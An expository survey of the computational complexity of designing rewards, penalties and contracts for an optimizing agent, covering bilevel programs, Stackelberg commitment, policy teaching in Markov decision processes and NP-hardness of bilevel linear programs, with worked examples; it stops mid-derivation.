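# The computational difficulty of designing rewards and penalties for an optimizing agent

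## The designer's problem and the measures of difficulty

In incentive design, a designer first sets rewards, penalties or rules, and an agent that sees them then does whatever brings it the highest total reward. For example, a government might pay farmers to keep their fertilizer use within a set range (Pujara and Sinha, *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, 2025). *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) introduces its model with a navigation app that offers coupons to drivers who take less-used roads. In both cases the designer can influence the outcome only through the agent's choices, so to compare two schemes it has to work out what the agent would do under each.

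The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied this arrangement in 1934, using two companies that make the same good. One fixes its output first, knowing how the other will react. Salas (2025) calculates in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* that the first mover's profit is an eighth higher, and the other's about 44% lower, than if both companies chose at once. Much of the later literature keeps Stackelberg's terms, leader and follower, while economists tend to say principal and agent.

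### One optimization inside another

A best response is a choice that gives the agent the highest total reward under the scheme it faces. Write $x$ for the scheme, $y$ for the agent's choice, $F(x,y)$ for what the pair is worth to the designer and $f(x,y)$ for what it is worth to the agent. The designer's problem is then

$$\max_{x,\,y}\; F(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in S(x), \qquad S(x) = \arg\max_{y'} f(x,y'),$$

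where $S(x)$ is the set of best responses to $x$, and both $x$ and $y'$ range over whatever the rules of the situation permit. Optimization researchers call this a bilevel program. (They usually write it with costs to minimize, which changes only the signs.) An ordinary constraint, such as a spending limit, takes one line of arithmetic to test. Testing the constraint $y \in S(x)$ means solving the agent's problem.

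The formula also assumes that the designer knows $f$. Salas points out that one can read a bilevel program as the leader's problem alone, with the inner problem as the leader's model of the follower. If that model is wrong, the designer will have solved the problem for a follower different from the real one, however good the algorithm.

A small example shows how the two levels interact. The agent has four actions. The designer can post a penalty on any of them, and each unit of penalty costs the designer 0.5, whether or not the agent takes the penalized action.

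| Action | Agent's payoff | Designer's payoff | Agent's payoff after a penalty of 5 on action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −20 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | −15 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

With no penalties, the agent takes action 1 and the designer loses 20. A penalty of 5 on action 1 makes the agent switch to action 2, where the designer loses 15 from the action and 2.5 from the penalty, or 17.5 in all. Raising the penalty further only increases the designer's loss, because the agent still prefers action 2 to actions 3 and 4. To get the agent to take action 3 or 4, which the designer prefers, the designer has to set several penalties together. Working them out for four actions takes a few lines of arithmetic.

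### When the agent is indifferent

Suppose the designer puts a penalty of exactly 1 on action 1. Actions 1 and 2 are now both worth 9 to the agent, and the formula does not determine which one the agent takes. The literature has two conventions for breaking such ties. Under optimistic tie-breaking, the agent picks the option that is best for the designer, here action 2, for a total of −15.5. Under pessimistic tie-breaking, it picks the option that is worst for the designer, here action 1, for a total of −20.5.

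Whether a best scheme exists can depend on the choice of convention. Salas gives an example in which the designer picks a number $x$ to minimize $|x| + y$, while the agent picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimize $-xy$. The agent picks 0 when $x$ is negative and 1 when $x$ is positive. At $x = 0$, every $y$ is equally good for it. An optimistic designer assumes the agent will then pick 0, so it sets $x = 0$ and achieves the minimum of 0. A pessimistic designer assumes the agent will pick 1, which gives a value of 1, and so prefers a slightly negative $x$. But any negative $x$ can be improved by moving it closer to 0, so no best choice exists. Pujara and Sinha add that pessimistic problems are also harder to work with. The designer must track both the agent's best responses and the worst of them for the designer, which in effect turns a two-level problem into a three-level one.

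For the four actions the two conventions hardly differ, since a penalty of 1.01 breaks the tie at almost no extra cost. The jump in the designer's total matters more. As the penalty on action 1 rises from 0 to 0.99, the total falls from −20 to about −20.5, because the penalty costs money without changing what the agent does. Just past 1, the total rises to about −15.5. A designer that adjusted its scheme in small steps and kept only the changes that helped would abandon the penalty long before it reached 1. Ben-Porat and colleagues make the same point about their own model, where two arbitrarily similar bonus schemes can differ without limit in their value to the designer.

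### Choices made in sequence

Many agents make a series of choices, each of which affects what they can do next. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

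*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) illustrates the designer's problem with a two-state example. The agent starts in state 1, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or move to state 2 for a reward of −1. The designer wants it in state 2 and can offer a bonus for moving. The agent stays if the bonus is below 1 and moves if it is above 1. At exactly 1 the agent is indifferent, and Savas and colleagues assume the worse outcome for the designer, which is that it stays. Every bonus above 1 therefore works, but there is no smallest one, so they look for schemes whose cost is within a small margin of the infimum.

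A third action also has a reward of −1 but reaches state 2 only half the time. If the designer offers a bonus of 2 on both ways of moving, the agent is again indifferent, and it will get to state 2 either way. The designer gives out a total bonus of 2 if the agent uses the reliable action, but an average of 4 if it uses the unreliable one, because the agent then needs two attempts on average and collects the bonus each time.

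The agent in this model looks only at its next reward. Ben-Porat and colleagues study an agent that looks further ahead. It maximizes the expected sum, over a fixed number of steps, of its own rewards and the designer's bonuses, with ties broken optimistically. Such an agent can have many policies to choose from, since two actions in each of 100 states already give $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. That number alone does not make the agent's task hard, because it can work backwards from the last step and settle each state once. According to Ben-Porat and colleagues, the problem becomes hard when someone has to select the bonuses and the best response simultaneously.

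### How to measure difficulty

Complexity theory deals mostly with decision problems, which are questions with a yes or no answer. In the decision version of a design problem, the question is whether some scheme gives the designer at least a stated amount. For example, can penalties on the four actions bring the designer's total to 0 or more? This restriction loses little, because a designer who can answer such questions can approximate the best total by raising and lowering the stated amount.

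An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Picking the largest of $n$ numbers takes about $n$ steps, and comparing every pair takes about $n^2$, which is 10,000 for 100 numbers. Trying every subset of 100 numbers takes $2^{100}$ steps, which is more than any computer can finish. Researchers who call a method efficient usually mean that it runs in polynomial time.

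NP is the class of decision problems whose yes-answers have certificates that can be checked in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates this with Sudoku, where filling in the grid may take an hour but checking a full one takes seconds. The theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity: deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a given list of 300 names, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying all the groups. The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have certificates of this kind.

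A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another. Suppose somebody wants to find 300 people of whom no two are friends. Swapping friendships and non-friendships turns this into Fortnow's task of finding 300 mutual friends, so a fast method for that task would also find mutual strangers. To show that a design problem is hard, one has to translate a problem already known to be hard into the design problem, by building an agent and a set of possible schemes such that the best scheme reveals the answer to the hard problem.

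A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The question about 300 friends is NP-complete once the group size becomes part of the input. So are tens of thousands of other problems, including the travelling salesman problem of deciding whether a tour of given cities can stay under a given length. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all of them.

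Some design problems lie higher, in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy ($\Sigma_2^p$), which holds questions of the form "is there a choice such that every reply fails?" Could Facebook delete 1,000 accounts so that no group of 300 mutual friends remains? A list of 1,000 accounts is no longer a certificate that one can readily check, because the checker would have to rule out every possible group. Whether a city can close ten roads so that every remaining route across town takes over an hour sounds like a similar question, but it is in NP because the checker need only compute the quickest remaining route, which is easy. As *Operational Research* (2023) describes it, the second level fits a leader whose decision must guarantee an outcome whatever the follower does. The level of the leader's problem depends largely on how hard the follower's problem is.

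The distinction matters in practice. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) observes that integer-programming solvers have done very well on some NP-complete problems but do much worse on problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Typical problems in PSPACE involve many rounds of choice and reply, such as deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A program can follow one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next. PSPACE contains NP and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and a problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE reduces to it.

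If the best scheme is out of reach, a designer may settle for a good one. The approximation factor measures how much worse than the optimum an algorithm's answer may be. With a factor of 2, the scheme it finds never costs more than twice the minimum. A problem that is hard to solve exactly may or may not be hard to approximate. Some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that get arbitrarily close to the optimum, and *Operational Research* notes that even hardness at the second level does not rule such algorithms out. Other problems are hard even to approximate. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains, makes it NP-hard for a range of optimization problems to do even slightly better than one standard approximation method.

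### What a hardness result assumes

NP-hardness is a property of a family of problems whose members grow in size, so no single problem, including the example with four actions, can be NP-hard. The result means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every problem in the family in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, and the problems a particular designer meets may be easy.

It also rests on the unproven conjecture that P, the class of decision problems that have polynomial-time algorithms, differs from NP. If the two were equal, every NP-complete problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Surveys sometimes omit this condition. Pujara and Sinha, for example, write that it has been proved that no polynomial-time algorithm solves linear bilevel problems, in which both parties have linear objectives and constraints. But *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*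 (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) reports that the decision version of these problems lies in NP, so an unconditional proof would also prove that P differs from NP.

In early December 2026, whether P equals NP was still an open question. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he believed they differ and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96%. He had just raised it from 95%, after models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. A day later he wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP itself felt close.

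3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether a list of logical conditions, called clauses, on $n$ true-or-false variables can all be satisfied. A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that solving it takes time that grows exponentially in $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, and OpenAI published a refutation at about the same time. NP-hardness is therefore no longer good grounds for expecting a problem to take exponential time, though it still implies more than polynomial time if P differs from NP. This changes nothing in practice for a designer today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far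 more than any machine could store.

The answer to whether P equals NP also might not determine how hard problems are to solve in practice. Fortnow allows that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that existing solvers might work well on the problems people care about even if P differs from NP.

### Existence, finding and checking

The question "Is it hard to design good incentives?" combines three questions with different answers: whether a good scheme exists, whether the designer can find it quickly, and whether anyone can quickly check a proposed scheme.

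Savas and colleagues study a designer who wants an agent to reach a target state with the highest possible probability but does not know which of several reward functions the agent has. A scheme that works always exists, and the designer can construct one in polynomial time. The designer computes a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the target, then attaches to each of its actions a bonus slightly larger than the most that any version of the agent would give up by taking that action. This scheme may pay far more than necessary, but finding the cheapest one that works is PSPACE-hard.

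Similarly, checking what a proposed scheme is worth is easier than checking that no other scheme does better. To find a scheme's worth, one computes the agent's best response and the designer's resulting payoff. For the four actions, one finds the best response by subtracting the penalties and picking the largest number; for an MDP of the kind Ben-Porat and colleagues study, one works backwards from the last step. But Sugishita and Carvalho prove that deciding whether a given solution of a bilevel linear program is optimal is coNP-complete, even when the designer controls a single number between 0 and 1. An auditor can thus confirm in polynomial time that a scheme delivers what its designer promised, but unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can rule out a better scheme in every case. Even the easier check is fast only if the agent's best response is quick to compute. Where the agent's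 own problem is NP-hard, predicting the outcome of a single scheme can be as hard as any problem in NP.

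## Cases where the best rewards can be computed quickly

When an agent has only a few possible responses, the designer can find its best scheme by considering each response in turn. For each one, it computes the cheapest scheme that makes that response optimal for the agent, and how much it would have left after paying for it. It then adopts the scheme that leaves it the most. Fixing the response removes the inner optimization, because the condition $y \in S(x)$ becomes a list of inequalities, one for each alternative, requiring that the alternative be worth no more to the agent than the chosen response.

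### One response at a time

The four actions from the previous section are worth 10, 9, 6 and 5 to the agent and −20, −15, 4 and 8 to the designer. If the agent breaks ties in the designer's favor, the designer can induce action 3 by lowering the agent's values for actions 1 and 2 to 6, with penalties of 4 and 3. At 0.5 per unit, these penalties reduce the designer's payoff by 3.5, leaving 0.5. Inducing action 4 requires penalties on all three other actions but leaves the designer with more.

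| Action to induce | Penalties on actions 1, 2 and 3 | Cost of the penalties | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | −15.5 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5, 4, 1 | 5 | 3 |

The best scheme induces action 4 and gives the designer a payoff of 3. If the agent broke ties against the designer, the designer would have to raise each of the three penalties slightly, say by 0.01, and would get 2.985.

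For $n$ actions, the procedure takes roughly $n^2$ subtractions. It also avoids the jumps in the designer's total that mislead a designer who adjusts penalties in small steps. Among schemes that induce the same action, the total falls continuously as the penalties grow, so the best scheme is easy to find on the border where the agent is indifferent.

Subtraction no longer suffices when the designer sees only the results of the agent's work. An employer in this position has to attach payments to results, and a payment for one result makes every action that can lead to it more attractive. The designer then needs a linear program for each action. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function of several numbers subject to linear inequalities, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for it. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*,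 trace the idea of one program per action to work by Grossman and Hart in 1983. Write $q_{ij}$ for the probability that action $i$ leads to result $j$, $c_i$ for what the action costs the agent, and $t_j$ for the payment attached to result $j$. The cheapest way to induce action $i$ is the solution of

$$\min_{t \ge 0}\; \sum_j q_{ij}t_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j q_{ij}t_j - c_i \;\ge\; \sum_j q_{kj}t_j - c_k \quad \text{for every other action } k.$$

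In their example, the agent can idle, make a moderate effort or work hard, at a cost to itself of 0, 1 or 2. Idling produces nothing. A moderate effort produces a result worth 1 or 7 to the designer with equal probability, and hard work produces the 7 five times out of six and the 1 otherwise. The average results are worth 0, 4 and 6. To induce a moderate effort, the designer need only cover the agent's cost of 1, which leaves 3. To induce hard work, it pays 3 when the result is worth 7 and nothing otherwise. The average payment is 2.5, which leaves 3.5, so this is the best contract. Under it, the agent nets 0.5 from either level of effort and is assumed to choose the one the designer prefers. If the designer could see the effort, it could pay just 2 for hard work and keep 0.5 more.

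Some of the programs may have no solution, which means that no payments can induce the corresponding action. Hermalin and Katz showed in 1991 that this happens when the agent can produce the same mixture of results at a lower average cost by randomizing among its other actions. The designer excludes such actions. Dütting and colleagues warn that the best contract is sensitive to small errors in the probabilities and costs, which the method assumes are known exactly.

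### Committing to a mixed strategy

A scheme can also consist of the designer's own behaviour. A security force, for example, can fix how often it will guard each entrance, and an attacker who watches for long enough will learn the frequencies. Conitzer and Korzhyk mention in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (2011) that Los Angeles International Airport has used techniques from this field to randomize its checkpoints and canine units.

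Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm gave the basic method in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2006). The designer has a list of actions $a$, the agent has a list of actions $b$, and a table gives the payoffs $F(a,b)$ and $f(a,b)$ for each pair. The designer commits to playing each action $a$ with probability $p_a$. For each response $b$, it solves the linear program

$$\max_{p}\; \sum_a p_a F(a,b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a p_a f(a,b) \ge \sum_a p_a f(a,b') \;\text{ for every } b', \qquad \sum_a p_a = 1, \quad p_a \ge 0.$$

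The first set of constraints ensures that $b$ is a best response, and the rest ensure that the $p_a$ form a probability distribution. The designer commits to the solution of the program with the highest value. It needs to consider only responses in which the agent plays a single action, because if the agent randomizes among several best responses, each is equally good for the agent and at least one is at least as good for the designer as the mixture.

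Conitzer and Sandholm illustrate the value of commitment with a two-by-two game. In each cell the designer's payoff comes first.

| | Agent plays L | Agent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Designer plays U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Designer plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without commitment, the designer plays U, which gives it more than D whatever the agent does. The agent expects this and plays L, so the designer gets 2. If the designer can commit to D, the agent prefers R and the designer gets 3. The designer loses 1 by playing D instead of U but gains 2 because the agent switches to R.

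Now let the designer play U with probability $p$. The agent gets $p$ from L and $1-p$ from R. The program for L maximizes $2p + (1-p)$ subject to $p \ge 0.5$ and reaches 2 at $p = 1$. The program for R maximizes $4p + 3(1-p)$ subject to $p \le 0.5$ and reaches 3.5 at $p = 0.5$. The designer therefore plays U with probability 0.5 and gets 3.5.

This optimum is again at a point where the agent is indifferent between L and R. If the designer played U with probability 0.51, the agent would switch to L and the designer's average would drop to 1.51. At 0.49, the agent strictly prefers R and the designer gets 3.49, so the designer gives up very little by avoiding the tie. Conitzer and Korzhyk make this point with the same game, except that the designer's payoffs are all lower by 1.

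They also merge the separate programs into one. The merged program has a variable for every pair of actions, grouped into one block for each response. A solution that spreads its weight over several blocks is an average of solutions to the separate programs, so it cannot be better than the best of them. Some optimal solution therefore uses a single block, and the merged program gives the same answer as the separate ones. On games with 50 actions for each side, the merged program was usually much faster, though preliminary tests suggested that it scales less well to larger games.

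Randomizing helps the designer only if the agent knows the probabilities but does not see the designer's move before choosing its own. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) point out in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that an agent who sees the move first will respond to it, so randomizing gains the designer nothing.

### Adding payments

Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the designer promise payments as well as choose its own action. Suppose it commits to a single action $a$ and wants the agent to respond with $b$. The least payment that achieves this is

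$$\max_{b'} f(a,b') - f(a,b),$$

the difference between the agent's best payoff against $a$ and its payoff from $b$. The designer computes what each cell of the table would be worth to it after this payment and picks the best cell. The time this takes is proportional to the size of the table, and no correct algorithm can do better, since it has to read every entry at least once.

For the four actions, a payment of 5 induces action 4 and leaves the designer 3, the same as the best penalty scheme. A payment of 4 induces action 3 and leaves the designer 0, compared with 0.5 using penalties. A payment has to cover only the largest gap between the target action and an alternative, while penalties have to close the gap for every alternative the agent prefers. If the agent had ten more actions worth 9 to it, inducing action 4 with penalties would cost another 20, but the payment would still be 5.

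When the designer can mix its own actions too, each linear program needs only one more variable, $P$, for the average payment that the agent receives for playing $b$. The designer subtracts $P$ from its own payoff and adds it to the agent's payoff from $b$:

$$\max_{p,\,P \ge 0}\; \sum_a p_a F(a,b) - P \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a p_a f(a,b) + P \ge \sum_a p_a f(a,b') \;\text{ for every } b',$$

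with the $p_a$ again forming a probability distribution. Sauerberg and Oesterheld credit this result to Gupta and Schewe, who proved it in 2015.

In the two-by-two game, payments don't help the designer. By paying for R, the designer could play U more than half the time, but each extra 0.01 of probability on U gains it only 0.01 and requires another 0.02 in payment. In a slightly larger game from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the designer needs both instruments.

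| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Middle | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer plays Top | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| Designer plays Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

The designer gains only when it plays Bottom and the agent plays Left. If the designer always plays Bottom, it must pay the agent 2 to give up Middle, which uses up the whole gain. Playing Top part of the time makes Middle less attractive, but Right is always at least as good for the agent as Left, so without payments the agent will choose Left only if the designer always plays Top, which loses the designer 1. The best commitment is to play Top a third of the time and pay the agent 1 whenever Bottom and Left occur. All three responses are then worth two thirds to the agent, which breaks the tie in the designer's favor, and the designer nets one third.

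These methods assume that there is only one agent, that the designer knows its payoffs, and that a table lists everything it might do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that adding a second agent, or uncertainty about the agent's type, can make the problem hard.

### Inducing a named policy

In a Markov decision process, where the agent's responses are policies, a designer who already knows which policy it wants can compute the best rewards by solving a single linear program, even though a table of all the policies could be enormous.

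Consider an agent that acts indefinitely and discounts the future, so that a reward received $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent's own reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $R(s,a)$. The designer adds a bonus or penalty $\delta(s,a)$, which makes the total $r(s,a) = R(s,a) + \delta(s,a)$. The target policy $\pi$ names an action $\pi(s)$ in each state. Its value to the agent from state $s$ onwards satisfies

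$$V^\pi(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. The target policy is optimal for the agent exactly when, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$V^\pi(s) \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

The left side is the value of following the policy from $s$, and the right side is the value of taking $a$ once and following the policy afterwards. By a standard result about these processes, if no such single departure increases the value in any state, no combination of departures does either. With 20 states and 5 actions, 80 inequalities therefore replace a comparison with every other policy.

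Because the target policy is fixed, the transition probabilities in the first equation are constants. The equations are then linear, and solving them gives each $V^\pi(s)$ as a weighted sum of the rewards. The inequalities are therefore linear in the rewards too, and so in the designer's adjustments. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized the rewards that make a given policy optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, the condition takes the compact form

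$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where $R$ is now the vector of state rewards, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the transition matrices for following the policy and for taking action $a$ everywhere. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the vector of values. Each line of the condition requires that the policy's action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that $a$ leads to.

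Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, choose incentives using the same inequalities that Ng and Russell used to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Their linear program minimizes the designer's expected discounted spending when the agent follows the target policy. The constraints are a spending limit, a ban on negative incentives and the optimality inequalities, with a small margin added so that no alternative is as good for the agent as the target action. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, also give a linear program for inducing a target policy when the designer knows the agent's rewards, and test their methods on a simulated advertising network.

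A variant of the previous section's two-state example shows how the inequalities include future rewards. The agent again gets 0 for staying in state 1 and −1 for moving to state 2, but it then stays in state 2 permanently and receives 0.1 at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, being in state 2 is worth $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. Moving with a bonus of $\delta$ is therefore worth $-1 + \delta + 0.9 = \delta - 0.1$, while staying for one step and then moving is worth $0.9(\delta - 0.1)$. Moving now is at least as good whenever $\delta$ is 0.1 or more. The short-sighted agent in the earlier example needed a bonus of more than 1, but this agent needs less because the discounted future rewards from state 2 offset 0.9 of the penalty for moving.

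If the designer can reward only states, some policies are impossible to induce strictly. Zhang and Parkes give the example of two states between which the agent can move freely, and a target policy of staying put in both. The agent would strictly prefer to stay in both only if each state were worth more than the other, which is impossible. A designer who can reward pairs of states and actions avoids the problem by rewarding the action of staying in each state.

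The program assumes that the agent plans optimally, adds the incentives to its existing rewards and does not otherwise change those rewards. It also assumes that the agent does not change its behavior now to influence later incentives. Under these conditions, the method extends beyond MDPs. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) treats the task as inverse optimization, which means looking for a change to a problem that makes a chosen decision optimal. This is a linear program if the objective and constraints are linear and the number of constraints is manageable.

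### When incentives are free

So far the designer has had to search for the cheapest incentive scheme, but it may not need to search if incentives cost it nothing.

If the designer can replace the agent's reward function with any other function free of charge, it can give the agent the designer's own utility function $F$. The agent then picks the available choice with the highest $F$. No other scheme can do better, since every scheme ends in one of the same choices. The bilevel problem becomes a single maximization, which the agent carries out. In the four-action example, the agent would take action 4 and the designer would get 8 instead of 3.

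This argument assumes that the designer can replace the agent's rewards. Zhang and Parkes contrast their problem with the 2004 work of Abbeel and Ng, who learned a reward function from a human expert and used it to control a machine. A designer who can only add incentives to the agent's existing rewards would have to know those rewards exactly to cancel them. The argument also assumes that the designer can write down its utility for every outcome and that the agent can maximize that utility.

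The outcome is very different when the designer has to pay the agent's reward. In the contract example, if the designer passes on the full value of every result, the agent weighs that value against the cost of its effort. It works hard, which maximizes the joint surplus, and keeps the entire surplus of 4. The designer gets 0, compared with 3.5 under the best contract. The designer could recover the surplus by charging the agent a fee in advance, but Dütting and colleagues follow the usual practice of ruling out payments from the agent to the designer.

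Unlimited penalties also remove the need for a search. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents*, prove that a designer can always induce a target policy by attaching a penalty of

$$\frac{2h}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

to every action that departs from it, where the agent's own rewards lie between $-h$ and $h$ and $\varepsilon$ is any positive margin. From any state, the agent's own rewards can add up to at most $h/(1-\gamma)$ and at least $-h/(1-\gamma)$. One penalty exceeds the difference, so nothing the agent could gain later would make up for it. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, any penalty above 20 is enough. The designer need not know the agent's rewards beyond this bound, and an agent that responds optimally never incurs a penalty.

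The same reasoning applies when the designer has a list of bad actions but no complete policy in mind. A large enough penalty on each listed action stops the agent from taking any of them, provided that every state the agent can reach has at least one unlisted action. The agent still picks whichever unlisted action it prefers. The designer must also be able to detect the bad actions wherever they occur, and the list must be complete, because the agent may otherwise switch to a bad action that is missing from it, as it did when the designer penalized only action 1.

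Above all, the argument works only if the designer can set penalties of any size at no cost. At the example's price of 0.5 per unit, penalties of 20 on each of the first three actions would cost 30 to secure an action worth 8. A designer who has to pay for penalties must again calculate how small each one can be.

### When the designer has no policy in mind

Often the designer cares about results and does not know in advance which policy to aim for. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of a teacher who would welcome many different study methods but does not know the most effective one that a limited supply of gold stars will bring about. The designer must then solve for the policy as well as the rewards. Because the agent's values depend on both, the inequalities that were linear for a fixed policy become nonlinear.

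*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a designer who sees only how the state changes and pays the agent accordingly over a fixed number of steps. If payments may depend on everything that has happened so far, the designer can compute a nearly optimal scheme in polynomial time. If the agent reaches a state by the wrong route, such a scheme can punish it with low pay from then on. A full record of past events would be too long to handle, but the designer can compress it into one number, the amount the agent expects to earn in the remaining steps if it follows the plan. The algorithm first finds a scheme under which the agent can gain at most a little by deviating, then adjusts the payments to remove that gain with little loss to the designer. If payments may depend only on the current state and step, the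 designer has fewer schemes to choose from, but finding even an approximately optimal one is NP-hard.

A designer restricted to fixed rewards could still try the method that worked for the four actions, solving one linear program for each policy. That method was fast for tables because a table lists every response, so the number of programs could not exceed the size of the input. An MDP determines the agent's policies without listing them. Zhang and Parkes ran experiments on problems with up to 20 states and 5 actions. A problem of that size takes at most 2,000 transition probabilities to describe but gives the agent $5^{20}$ policies, or about 95 trillion. At a thousand linear programs a second, a computer would take about 3,000 years to solve them all, and each additional state would multiply the time by five.

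## Bilevel linear programs and why they are NP-hard

An MDP can give an agent trillions of policies without listing any of them. A few dozen linear inequalities can do the same for an agent that chooses amounts, such as how many hours to spend on each task. In a bilevel linear program, the designer chooses a list of numbers $x$, the agent responds with a list of numbers $y$, and both have linear objectives and linear constraints:

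$$\max_{x,\,y}\; c^\top x + d^\top y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax + By \le a, \qquad y \in \arg\max_{y'} \{\, q^\top y' : Cx + Dy' \le b \,\}.$$

Here the designer influences the agent by changing the limits on what it can do, as with a quota or a budget. The constraints $Ax + By \le a$ belong to the designer, and those that involve $y$ are called coupling constraints. The agent ignores them, so the designer has to choose an $x$ for which the agent's best response satisfies them.

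For any given $x$, the agent's problem is a linear program, which it can solve in polynomial time. The whole problem would also be a linear program if one party chose both $x$ and $y$. It becomes NP-hard only because a second party with a different objective chooses $y$.

### A feasible set made of pieces

A standard theorem of linear programming gives a test for whether $y$ is a best response to $x$. Given that $y$ satisfies the agent's $m$ constraints, it is a best response exactly when there are multipliers $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m \ge 0$ such that

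$$D^\top \mu = q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu_i\,(b - Cx - Dy)_i = 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The multiplier $\mu_i$ measures how much the agent would gain if the designer loosened constraint $i$ slightly. Since each product must be zero, every constraint either has a multiplier of zero or holds with equality. If we fix the set of constraints that hold with equality, the remaining conditions on $x$ and $y$ are linear, so the pairs that satisfy them form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The designer's feasible set is the union of these polyhedra. Sugishita and Carvalho show that we can decide which sets of constraints to include without knowing $x$, because $x$ does not appear in $D^\top \mu = q$.

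The method of the previous section therefore still works in principle, with one linear program for each polyhedron. But $m$ constraints have $2^m$ subsets, as Salas points out, and for 50 constraints that is about $10^{15}$.

Henke, Lefebvre and colleagues (2024), in *On Coupling Constraints in Linear Bilevel Optimization*, give an example small enough to draw. The designer picks a number $x$ and wants to make $x + 6y$ as small as possible. The agent maximizes $y$ subject to

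$$y \le 2x, \qquad y \le 6 - x, \qquad y \ge \frac{x-3}{6}, \qquad y \ge 1 - \frac{x}{3}.$$

The agent picks the smaller of $2x$ and $6-x$, so the graph of its best responses rises to $y = 4$ at $x = 2$ and then falls. Each side of the graph is a line segment, which is a polyhedron, and on each side one of the two upper limits holds with equality. The whole graph is not a convex set, because it contains $(1, 2)$ and $(4, 2)$ but not their midpoint $(2.5, 2)$. At $x = 2.5$ the agent would choose $y = 3.5$.

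The designer also has a coupling constraint, $5y \le 12.5 + x$, which rules out the top of the tent and leaves two separate segments, one with $x$ between about 0.43 and 1.39 and the other with $x$ between about 2.92 and 5.57. The lowest cost is about 5.6 on the left segment and about 8.1 on the right. A designer who started on the right and made only small improvements would end at 8.1 and never reach the left segment. Henke and colleagues cite a 1989 theorem by Benson that a feasible set can be disconnected like this only if there are coupling constraints. Without them, the set usually still bends.

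### Forcing a yes-or-no choice

With a tent of this kind, a problem in which every quantity can vary continuously can still encode yes-or-no choices. Let the designer choose $x$ between 0 and 1, and let the agent maximize $y$ subject to $y \le x$, $y \le 1 - x$ and $y \ge 0$. The agent picks

$$y = \min(x,\, 1-x),$$

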